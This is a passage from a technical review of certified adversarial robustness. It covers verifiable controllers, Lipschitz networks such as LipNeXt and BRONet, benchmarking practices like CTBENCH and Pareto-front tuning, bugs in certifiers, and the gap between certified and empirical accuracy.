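A learned model adds another source of error. CAROL's guarantee is probabilistic, and it subtracts a term for the chance that the model is wrong at some step:

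(1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ) × C

Here T is the number of steps, C is a constant, and δ is the probability that the model's error exceeds its measured limit at a given step. In the experiments δ was 0.1, so the factor before C is 0.65 for ten steps and 0.88 for twenty. The proof also assumes that the randomness in the environment doesn't depend on the state.

### Controllers for systems with known equations

Engineers often know the equations of the system they want to control, so they don't need to learn a model of it. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) train controllers for such systems using zonotopes, which preserve some of the dependence between variables that intervals lose. The policy network maps a zonotope of possible observations to a zonotope of possible actions. Training raises the estimated value of the central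 action and penalises the logarithm of the action zonotope's width.

After training, a verifier computes a set containing every state the system can reach at each step. If the reward is minus the distance to a goal, the point in each set farthest from the goal gives a lower bound on the reward at that step. For instance, if the set lies on a line through the goal, with its centre 2 from the goal, and extends 0.5 either way, the reward is at least −2.5. Adding these bounds over all steps gives a certified lower bound on the modelled system's total reward.

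Wendl and colleagues tested a navigation task, an inverted pendulum and two simplified drones. Their set-trained agents could be verified under perturbations up to nine times as large as the other agents could. Training on attacks improved rewards under those attacks but not certified rewards. On the navigation task, two of four verification programs verified an ordinary agent, taking 423 and 130 seconds. All four verified the set-trained agent, with the same two taking 2 and 21 seconds.

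The simplest variant takes less than twice as long to train as an ordinary agent, but the resulting agents are more cautious, and one of the drones reached its goal more slowly. The certificates also depend on the equations matching the real system. On Hopper, Wendl and colleagues could show robustness against attacks but not certify it, because existing verifiers don't support such complex dynamics.

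In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) avoid following the system step by step. They instead prove that a controller is contracting, meaning that any two nearby trajectories move closer together at a guaranteed rate. They train the controller together with a second network that defines how to measure distance. The training loss uses CROWN-style bounds over a whole region of states, and a loss of zero proves contraction throughout that region.

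The way the condition is written affects whether the proof succeeds. In one example, a quantity must never be positive. Interval arithmetic bounds it by [−5.75, 1.5] in the standard form, which doesn't rule out positive values. An equivalent form that combines terms before multiplying gives [−5, 0], which proves the condition.

They applied the method to a drone model with ten state variables, and training took under 11 minutes. The certified region covers positions up to 10 units from the centre along each axis and tilts of up to 22.5°. Within it, the learned distance between two trajectories halves about every seven time units. The check requires 1,024 matrices for ten variables, and this number doubles with each additional variable.

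This guarantee can hold for an unlimited time, but it covers neither perturbed observations nor total reward. It applies only while the drone stays in the region. The drone provably stays there if it starts close enough to a planned path that stays far enough from the region's edge. From other starting points, some simulated drones left the region, although the controller brought them back.

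## Scaling to larger models and datasets

Certified training becomes harder as networks and images grow. In bound-based methods, the error of interval bounds compounds from layer to layer. Mao and colleagues found that networks trained with IBP did not improve beyond seven layers. Branch-and-bound can compensate for loose bounds, but De Palma notes that its worst-case running time grows exponentially with network size.

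Lipschitz networks need only one forward pass per certificate, whatever their size, but they are difficult to train. Keeping their layers orthogonal takes time and memory. When Lai and colleagues tried different orthogonal layers in the same architecture, they had room for 12 BRO layers but only six Cayley layers or two LOT layers. Lipschitz networks also tend to underfit, fitting even their training images poorly.

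### How far bound-based training has got

De Palma's largest test of CC-Dist used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with the images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. At an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, CC-Dist averaged 28.62% clean and 14.12% certified accuracy. CC-IBP, the same method without a teacher, reached 26.41% and 13.56%, and SortNet's certified accuracy was 9.54%. On the easier TinyImageNet, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the bound-based methods compared earlier, at 28.19%.

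Even a perfect verifier could add at most about 4 points to CC-Dist's certified accuracy on downscaled ImageNet, because attacks already cut its accuracy to 18.35%. The adversarially trained teacher, which has the same architecture, reached 40.30% clean accuracy and 25.34% under attack. Training the network to be verifiable therefore lowers accuracy more than the verifier's failures do.

### Lipschitz networks on full-size ImageNet

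Hu and colleagues brought fast deterministic certificates to full-size ImageNet in 2023 with LiResNet, a network built from residual blocks that each reduce to a single linear layer. The table shows the progress since then at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. The second row comes from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023). "Generated images" are extra training images from a diffusion model.

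| Network | Weights | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023) | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| LiResNet, improved recipe (2023) | 83 million | Yes | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| BRONet (2025) | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet (2025) | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

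Lai and colleagues measured how much each change contributed to BRONet's gains. They started from a larger LiResNet with 35.3% certified accuracy. The logit annealing loss added 1.3 percentage points, a different pooling layer 0.5 and the BRO layers another 0.5. Two million generated images then added 3.1 points, more than the other three changes together.

LipNeXt's lead over BRONet also depends on whether BRONet is trained with generated images. The larger LipNeXt certifies 3.6 points more than BRONet trained without them, but only 0.5 points more than BRONet trained with them, despite having 23 times as many weights. Its lead in clean accuracy is clearer, at almost 5 points over the better of the two BRONets.

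### How LipNeXt updates orthogonal matrices

LipNeXt keeps each weight matrix W orthogonal by changing it only through small rotations. If G is the ordinary gradient and η the learning rate, the basic update is

A = (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2

new W = W × exp(−(η/2) × A)

Since Aᵀ = −A, the exponential is orthogonal, and so is the new W. In practice, LipNeXt applies a version of this update that uses the running averages of Adam, a standard optimiser.

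The exponential is an infinite series, which takes too long to compute accurately for wide layers. But large networks need small learning rates, around 0.001, so the exponent B is usually tiny and a few terms are enough. LipNeXt chooses the number of terms by the size of B, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

- Below 0.05, it uses I + B + B²/2.
- From 0.05 to 0.25, it adds B³/6.
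- From 0.25 to 1, it also adds B⁴/24.
- From 1 upwards, it computes the full exponential.

According to *LipNeXt*, an update then needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. SOC truncates the same series, but it uses the exponential to build the whole weight matrix rather than a small change to that matrix, so it needs more terms.

Truncation leaves a small error. For a rotation by a small angle a in a plane, the three-term version multiplies lengths by √(1 + a⁴/4). Just below the 0.05 limit, that stretches them by about two parts in ten million. Because the error is always a stretch, it accumulates, and 100,000 such steps would stretch lengths by 2%. After each epoch, LipNeXt removes the accumulated error by setting all of W's singular values to 1, which gives the orthogonal matrix nearest to W.

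LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, a method that steadies training by periodically moving the weights halfway back to an earlier position. Averaging the current and earlier matrices would break orthogonality. For instance, the average of the identity matrix and a 90-degree rotation shrinks every input to 71% of its length. LipNeXt instead adds up the exponents of the steps taken since the earlier position and applies half the total to the earlier matrix.

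These updates run reliably in a 16-bit number format that modern graphics cards process quickly. LiResNet's norm estimates occasionally overflowed in that format, and BRONet's Fourier transforms require complex numbers, which use more memory. On eight H100 graphics cards, an ImageNet epoch takes 8.9 minutes for the billion-weight LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet.

### Why shifts replace convolutions

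A depthwise convolution filters each channel with its own small kernel and leaves other layers to mix the channels. *LipNeXt* states that, if the image wraps around at its edges, such a convolution preserves Euclidean length only if each kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The convolution then only shifts each channel and possibly flips its sign.

The published proof has a gap. It relies on two facts about the kernel's entries, that their squares add up to 1 and that their sum is 1 or −1. The kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) satisfies both, and on a ring of three pixels it even preserves length. The theorem does hold for a k-by-k kernel if the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high, by a different argument:

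1. An image with one bright pixel produces a copy of the kernel at that position, flipped or not depending on convention.
2. Two images with different bright pixels are perpendicular, and a linear map that preserves all lengths also preserves right angles. The two copies of the kernel must therefore be perpendicular.
3. If the kernel had several non-zero entries, one could place the copies so that only the first non-zero entry of one and the last of the other overlap. Their product isn't zero, so the copies wouldn't be perpendicular.
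4. The kernel therefore has one non-zero entry, which must be 1 or −1 to preserve length.

Since a length-preserving depthwise convolution can only shift, LipNeXt uses shifts directly. Each block works as follows:

1. It adds a learned number for each position, so that the network can tell positions apart.
2. It mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. It shifts a sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions and leaves the remaining three quarters in place.
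4. It reverses the mixing with Rᵀ, multiplies by a second orthogonal matrix and adds a bias.
5. It takes the absolute value in three quarters of the channels.

No step can increase the distance between two inputs. Absolute values are as expressive as MaxMin here, because rotating a pair of values by 45°, taking the absolute value of one, and rotating back gives the pair's maximum and minimum.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, a LipNeXt with 256 million weights certified 73.2% of images. It certified only 53.6% without shifts, because it could no longer combine information from different positions, and 67.4% with every channel shifted. Other choices mattered much less. Using MaxMin lowered certified accuracy by 0.5 points and leaving out the position numbers lowered it by 1.1, while the two measures that stabilise the updates each raised it by 0.8 to 0.9. Differences this small could partly be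 chance. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, found that changing only the random seed can change certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point.

### Width and depth

LipNeXt tests models of different sizes on 400 of the ImageNet classes at radius 1. Each row of the table has about twice as many weights as the row above, added by increasing width in the left half and depth in the right half. Each pair of numbers gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

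| Width, with 32 layers | Accuracy | Depth, with width 2,048 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% / 22.9% | 8 | 30.7% / 22.4% |
| 1,456 | 43.5% / 24.5% | 16 | 43.5% / 24.7% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% / 26.2% | 32 | 45.8% / 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% / 28.2% | 64 | 47.0% / 26.9% |
| 4,096 | 51.7% / 30.0% | 128 | 47.5% / 26.8% |

Each doubling of the weights by widening the network added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. The gains from adding depth shrank from 2.3 points to nothing. In a third experiment, where every network had a billion weights, 32 layers did best, at 30.0%, compared with 28.6% for 8 layers and 28.9% for 128.

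The evidence on depth is less reliable than it looks. The network with 128 layers and a width of 2,048 has a certified accuracy of 26.8% in one of these experiments and 28.9% in another. *LipNeXt* doesn't explain the difference, which is larger than most of the effects of depth.

### Radius 1 and randomized smoothing

The standard ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is a weaker requirement on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. A 224-by-224 ImageNet image contains 150,528 numbers. If the change is spread evenly, each number can change by only 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 255, compared with 0.65 on CIFAR-10. An ℓ2 radius of 1, which is usually used to test randomized smoothing, allows a change of about 0.66 per number on ImageNet.

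At radius 1, the LipNeXt with 2 billion weights reaches 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet. Smoothing did much better in 2019, when Cohen and colleagues used it to certify about 37% of ImageNet images at this radius. Later researchers improved on such results by using diffusion models to remove the noise that smoothing adds.

However, LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic and need one run of the model, while smoothing's certificates hold only with high probability and need so many runs that most researchers have tested smoothing on at most 1,000 images.

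### Generated training data

Larger Lipschitz networks can overfit CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images. The table shows this for LipNeXt.

| Weights | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
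| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, the larger network did worse at the two larger radii. With them, its certified accuracy rose by 6 points at the smallest radius and by almost 12 at the largest.

Altstidl and colleagues tested generated images on two ℓ2 and two ℓ∞ architectures. Their diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set and supplied 70% of the images in each epoch. Certified accuracy rose for all four architectures, by up to 5.28 points. SortNet reached 41.78% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, 1.39 points above its earlier record. The generated images acted as a regulariser. Removing dropout, which randomly drops values during training, hurt SortNet when it trained on real images alone but helped when generated images were added. Using more than a million generated images brought little further benefit, and in initial tests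 on a bound-based method, generated images made the results much worse.

*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* offers another explanation for the benefit. Generated images are easier to classify on average, so training can focus less on hard images and more on making the decision boundary robust.

It is less clear whether Lipschitz networks mainly lack capacity or data. In *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), Prach and Lampert wrote that fitting the training data generally seemed harder than generalising to new images. Their *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reported evidence against this view. After 3,000 epochs without data augmentation, a 1-Lipschitz network had almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images even at radius 1, but did much worse on test images. The network therefore had enough capacity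 to fit the available data, but it might not have enough for a much larger dataset.

They also trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, using more epochs for smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255. At that rate, going from 50,000 images to a million would add more than 20 points, about four times the largest gain that Altstidl and colleagues got from generated images. Prach and Lampert report that the trend extends to generated images, so the results conflict. One plausible reason for Altstidl and colleagues' smaller gains is that a generator trained on the same 50,000 images can't supply all the variety of new photographs.

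### Transformers

LipNeXt takes parts of its design from transformers, the architecture behind language models, but omits their attention layers because dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. In attention, each token (a piece of text or an image patch, represented by a list of numbers) has a query, a key and a value. The layer takes the dot product of a token's query with every key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values.

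Suppose each token in a self-attention layer is a single number that serves as its own query, key and value, and the three tokens are 0, c and −c. If the first token changes slightly, its output changes (2c² + 1)/3 times as much. This factor is 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100, so no constant bounds it for all inputs. It grows with the square of c because larger keys make the attention weights shift faster, and larger values make each shift change the output more.

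Attention does have a Lipschitz bound if its inputs have limited size. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, used this to train transformers with a known bound. They made three main changes:

- They divided the dot products by the number of dimensions d instead of the usual √d, which makes attention 1-Lipschitz when its inputs have an average size of 1.
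- In a network with N layers, they replaced the residual sum x + g(x) with a weighted average that gives g(x) a weight of 1/N. The average is 1-Lipschitz if g is, whereas the sum can double distances at every layer.
- They removed layer normalisation and limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step.

A small transformer with a bound below 2 predicted the next token in Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. The table shows results for transformers with 145 million weights on internet text.

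| Norm limit per weight matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| Standard transformer, no limit | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

Matching the standard transformer took four times as much text and a sensitivity bound of 10²⁶⁴, which would give certified radii far smaller than a computer's rounding errors. The network's true sensitivity is probably much lower, since its largest internal value on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard transformer. However, measurements on sample inputs can't replace a proof. Even the bound of 10 offers little protection against changes in wording, because replacing a word replaces its entire embedding, which is rarely a small change.

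## Comparing methods fairly

Published certified accuracy depends on the tuning, the code and the verifier as well as on the training method. Training and complete verification take so much computation that researchers often copied the figures for competing methods from earlier papers. Mao and colleagues point out that those papers used different verifiers and time limits and did too little tuning. Many also trained each network with three random seeds and reported only the best result.

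The choice of verifier alone can reverse a ranking. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that each of three verifiers certified on the same CNN7 networks at ℓ∞ radius 2/255. MN-BaB is a complete verifier that uses branch-and-bound.

| Training | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
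| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

Plain IBP training looks far better than MTL-IBP under either of the weaker verifiers, but it is more than 8 points behind under MN-BaB. The choice among strong verifiers matters much less. MN-BaB and OVAL, another branch-and-bound program, gave different results on only 15 of the 10,000 test images at 2/255 and on 9 at 8/255.

### CTBENCH and the retuned baselines

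Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH to remove these differences. The library contains six certified training methods and two adversarial ones. The main comparison uses each method to train a CNN7 with the same random seed. MN-BaB then runs for up to 1,000 seconds on each image that faster bounds fail to certify. Mao and colleagues also tuned each method's settings, including the ℓ1 penalty and the weight on the clean loss.

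While writing the library, they found two errors in existing code for batch normalisation:

- When a batch doesn't fit into memory, a program can process it in parts and add up the gradients. The old code normalised each part separately, so splitting a batch changed the result. CTBENCH uses the mean and variance of the full batch.
- The old code normalised unaltered images with the current batch's statistics, but used running averages from earlier batches for the attack and the robust loss. The two losses therefore came from slightly different networks, which made it impossible to train properly on a mixture of them. CTBENCH uses the current batch's statistics for both.

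After the second fix, adding some clean loss improved both clean and certified accuracy at small radii. The next table compares the published certified accuracies with those from CTBENCH.

| Data and ℓ∞ radius | IBP, published / CTBENCH | MTL-IBP, published / CTBENCH | MTL-IBP's lead in points, published / CTBENCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10% / 93.80% | 93.62% / 93.90% | 0.52 / 0.10 |
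| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85% / 55.99% | 63.24% / 64.41% | 10.39 / 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97% / 35.28% | 35.44% / 35.41% | 0.47 / 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87% / 19.82% | 26.09% / 27.73% | 8.22 / 7.91 |

MTL-IBP's lead almost disappears at large radii but mostly remains at small ones. Even at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is almost 6 points higher than IBP's.

The remaining difference in certified accuracy at 8/255 could easily be due to chance. Over three seeds, MTL-IBP averaged 35.23% and IBP 34.99%, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.28 points. STAPS had the highest average, 35.32%, although it ranked fifth of the six certified methods in the main comparison.

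It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from tuning and how much from better code. For IBP on MNIST at radius 0.3, the published settings gave 93.18% in CTBENCH, so nearly all of the gain came from tuning. But the code mattered much more in a test on CNN5, a smaller network. With identical settings, IBP certified 92.88% of images in CTBENCH and only 81.81% in the code of De Palma and colleagues, while MTL-IBP certified 92.49% and 91.45% respectively. IBP therefore led MTL-IBP slightly in CTBENCH but trailed it by almost 10 points in the other code. The test favours CTBENCH because Mao and colleagues had tuned the settings there.

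### Comparing whole trade-off curves

CTBENCH still reports one network per method, chosen mainly for certified accuracy. Suppose one method reaches 80% clean and 63% certified accuracy, and another reaches 78% and 64%. Neither result is better on both measures, and either method might match the other with different settings.

Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare Pareto fronts. A method's front is the set of its networks that remain after removing any that another of its networks beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. If the first method in the example also produced a network with 77% clean and 62% certified accuracy, that network would be removed, because the one with 80% and 63% is better on both.

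They found each front with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings to try. They ran 100 trials with each of three random seeds and merged the three fronts. The search covered the optimiser, the learning rate, the training radius, the warm-up length and each method's own settings. They scored networks during the search with fast incomplete verifiers, then used a complete verifier, α,β-CROWN, to check the networks on the front, or a selection if many were nearly identical.

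The table gives the two ends of each front on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy before certified accuracy.

| ℓ∞ radius | Method | Network with the highest clean accuracy | Network with the highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 75.26% / 54.29% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 79.49% / 54.13% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 83.10% / 60.03% | 79.90% / 64.49% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 81.54% / 62.82% | 79.10% / 64.61% |
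| 8/255 | IBP | 62.20% / 28.33% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 61.43% / 28.72% | 49.73% / 34.78% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 59.12% / 28.68% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 58.82% / 32.55% | 51.87% / 35.74% |

At 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute to the combined front of all four methods. Kaulen and colleagues call them complementary, but MTL-IBP's advantage in certified accuracy at this radius is only 0.12 points. The difference is clearer on TinyImageNet, where one MTL-IBP network reached 39.75% clean and 30.67% certified accuracy, and one SABR network reached 42.10% and 27.42%. With this much tuning, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is higher than the 28.19% reported for the newer AD-CERT.

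All four methods contribute to the combined front at 8/255. IBP and CROWN-IBP do best when clean accuracy matters more, while SABR and MTL-IBP do best when certified accuracy matters more. The best certified accuracy is only 0.39 points above that of plain IBP, so the newer losses have brought little progress at this radius.

CROWN-IBP improved most at 2/255, where Kaulen and colleagues report a gain in clean accuracy of nearly 6 points over the best earlier result. In the closest pair of networks they list, clean accuracy rises from 71.52% to 76.78% and certified accuracy from 53.97% to 59.86%. One reason is that they restored the gradual shift from clean to certified loss, which later versions of IBP and CROWN-IBP training had dropped. The best settings also kept much of the tighter CROWN-IBP bound until the end of training at 2/255, but almost none of it at 8/255. Lee and colleagues had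 similarly found that switching to pure IBP helps only at the larger radius.

Differences in code probably don't explain these gains. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with each method's published settings, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 came within one percentage point of the published figures.

The search relied on fast verifiers, so in some cases it may have missed settings that suit branch-and-bound. On the final fronts, the rank correlation between the fast score and the complete verifier's result averaged 0.76, where 1 means the same order. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, it was only 0.33, based on ten networks.

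### Tuning on the test set

Researchers commonly choose settings by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to keep their figures comparable with earlier ones. The practice inflates results because it also selects for luck. If twenty settings are equally good but chance makes their measured accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest measured accuracy will be about 0.9 points above their true accuracy.

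To test the effect, they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing settings. The new front was worse than the old one for every method at 2/255, and worse almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well these methods work on new images.

The size of the overestimate is less certain, because setting images aside also leaves fewer for training. Kaulen and colleagues don't mention retraining the chosen networks on the full training set. Prach and Lampert found that doubling the data adds about 5 points of certified accuracy in Lipschitz networks. If the same held here, training on a fifth fewer images would lower certified accuracy by about 1.6 points, even if luck played no part in the selection.

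Chance also affects which networks reach a front, since the search trains each one only once. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected networks with three seeds, some were worse than others on both measures. They therefore treat a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points. AD-CERT's published lead over CC-Dist at 2/255 is just below that threshold.

### How long the verifier needs

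A longer time limit raises certified accuracy but hardly changes which settings look best. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the CIFAR-10 fronts practically unchanged, with most of the same networks on them at slightly lower certified accuracies. At 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR, a factor of six to seven, although the paper describes it as more than ten. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds.

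Reducing the number of trials did more harm, because some important improvements appeared only after 75 trials with a given seed. Kaulen and colleagues recommend short time limits for tuning and long ones for final results. They also want researchers to aim for networks that need little computation to verify, instead of using ever longer limits to gain a few more certificates. Even with short limits, a fair comparison still takes a lot of computation. The search for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet took 1,577 hours before complete verification began.

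### Whether the certificates are valid

A fair comparison also requires the certificates to be correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, found errors in the published code for GloRo, the Lipschitz method with an extra "not certified" class. When power iteration rescaled its vector to length 1, the code first added 0.000000001 to the length to avoid dividing by zero. In a layer with very small weights, the length can be smaller than this constant, so the rescaled vector is too short and the estimate of the layer's norm is too small.

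An attacker can exploit an error in GloRo's certification code to make a fragile network look robust. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer while doubling those in its last. This barely changes the network's true sensitivity, but the code reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified test images. In a separate error, the code certified an input at every radius if the network gave all classes the same score.

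They then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks a proof of the program's correctness. The certifier uses exact fractions and computes an upper bound on each norm. On networks trained normally with GloRo, its certified accuracies were 0.01 to 0.22 points below those from GloRo's own code. The errors therefore matter mainly when someone untrustworthy supplies the network or its inputs. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and computing the bounds for a CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours.

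Its proof also assumes that the network itself computes without rounding. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) had already shown in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* that rounding errors can invalidate certificates. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) gives examples where the verified certifier certifies an image, but the network, run in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, assigns a different class to another image within radius 0.3. This can happen only if the rounding errors exceed the slack in the certificate.

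Verifiers for ReLU networks have had errors too. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trained 26 networks with 206 counterexamples that ordinary attacks were unlikely to find. A verifier that certifies any of these cases must be wrong, and the test exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers, including α,β-CROWN. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the annual verifier competition has since adopted a version of the test.

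### Why ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results don't belong in one ranking

On CIFAR-10, the largest LipNeXt certifies 81.7% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, while AD-CERT certifies 65.08% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. These figures don't show which network is more robust, because neither ball contains the other. The ℓ2 ball allows larger changes to a single input value, but the corners of the ℓ∞ ball lie outside it, at an ℓ2 distance of about 111/255.

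Converting between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ certificates is possible but makes the guarantee much weaker. An ℓ2 certificate at 36/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.65/255, and an ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 2/255.

The methods are also specialised for particular norms. Interval bounds suit ℓ∞ because the ball is already a box, but the smallest box around an ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 lets every input value change by 36/255 at once. Mao and colleagues left other norms out of CTBENCH and wrote that no scalable deterministic training method existed for them, which overlooks Lipschitz networks. Results for Lipschitz networks usually appear in separate tables, and these networks often have far more weights than CNN7 and use generated training images, so the published figures wouldn't be directly comparable even under a common threat model.

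## Why certified accuracy lags, and what certifiability costs

On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the ReLU methods compared earlier, at 35.84%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 adversarially trained networks, and the most robust one at this radius keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack. A better verifier could close less than one point of this 39-point gap.

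### Splitting the gap into parts

The table breaks the gap into steps. The accuracies under attack come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

| Network | 8/255 | 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network, adversarially trained, under attack | 75.28% | 76.14% |
| CNN7, adversarially trained, under attack | 41.99% | 72.41% |
| CNN7, AD-CERT, under attack | 36.69% | 68.39% |
| CNN7, AD-CERT, certified | 35.84% | 65.08% |

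The last three rows come from Melis and colleagues, whose AD-CERT student has the same architecture as its adversarially trained teacher. At 8/255, model size, data and training methods account for 33.3 points of the gap, and training the student to be certifiable accounts for another 5.3. The remaining 0.85 points are images on which the attacks failed but the verifier found no proof, so even a perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 points.

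At 2/255, the same three steps are 3.7, 4.0 and 3.3 points, so the verifier matters much more. The top figure comes from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), which trained a wide 28-layer network on one-step attacks, which take little compute. It is not a record, and a network trained with as much data as the leaders at 8/255 would probably do better. RobustBench, the leaderboard that Bunzel used, doesn't cover this radius.

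The size of the middle step depends on the quality of the adversarial training. In Mao and colleagues' CTBENCH, a CNN7 trained with plain PGD had 35.93% accuracy under attack at 8/255, slightly less than the AD-CERT student. EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training, reached 42.48%, only about two points above SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39%.

### What scale contributes

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness grows with model size and data. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images and fitted the loss with a formula:

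loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. E falls as the generated images become more realistic. According to the fit, the previous record holder had too many weights for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same training computation, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% accuracy under attack, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network, which had 267 million.

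Their largest network, which has 94 layers and was trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71%. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) then raised this to 75.28% without retraining, by suppressing small variations of the network's internal features around their means. Attacks rely on these variations more than ordinary classification does.

The network with 79 million weights is less than five times as large as CNN7, but it has 82 layers. Certified training has not been able to use such depth, and IBP-trained networks stopped improving beyond seven layers. Generated images also made early results with a bound-based method much worse. The need for tight bounds keeps the networks shallow, so some of the 33 points attributed to scale are an indirect effect of requiring certifiability.

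Scale has limits for adversarial training too. The fitted formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024.

To find out why accuracy levels off, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. They averaged about 64% correct. If they had classified all the other attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. Using these answers and GPT-4's, the team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people saw the same wrong class as the network.

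Three people from one team are a small sample, and they also misclassified some of the unaltered pictures. Still, the test suggests that 100% certified accuracy at 8/255 is the wrong target, because certifying some images would guarantee, for example, that the network still classifies a picture as a horse after it has been altered to look like something else.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Training for certifiability reduces accuracy more on unaltered images than on attacked ones. The table lists CNN7's clean accuracy after ordinary, adversarial and AD-CERT training.

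| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Ordinary | Adversarial (teacher) | AD-CERT (student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.43% | 98.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 79.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 73.55% | 53.69% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 40.06% |

At the smaller CIFAR-10 radius and on TinyImageNet, adversarial training barely reduces accuracy, and most of the loss comes from making the network certifiable. At the larger CIFAR-10 radius, 8/255, adversarial training reduces accuracy by 17.7 points and certifiability by another 19.9. The 19.9 figure understates the loss from certifiability, because the CNN7 trained with EDAC had 78.95% clean accuracy, 25 points more than the AD-CERT student, and was also more robust than the teacher in the table.

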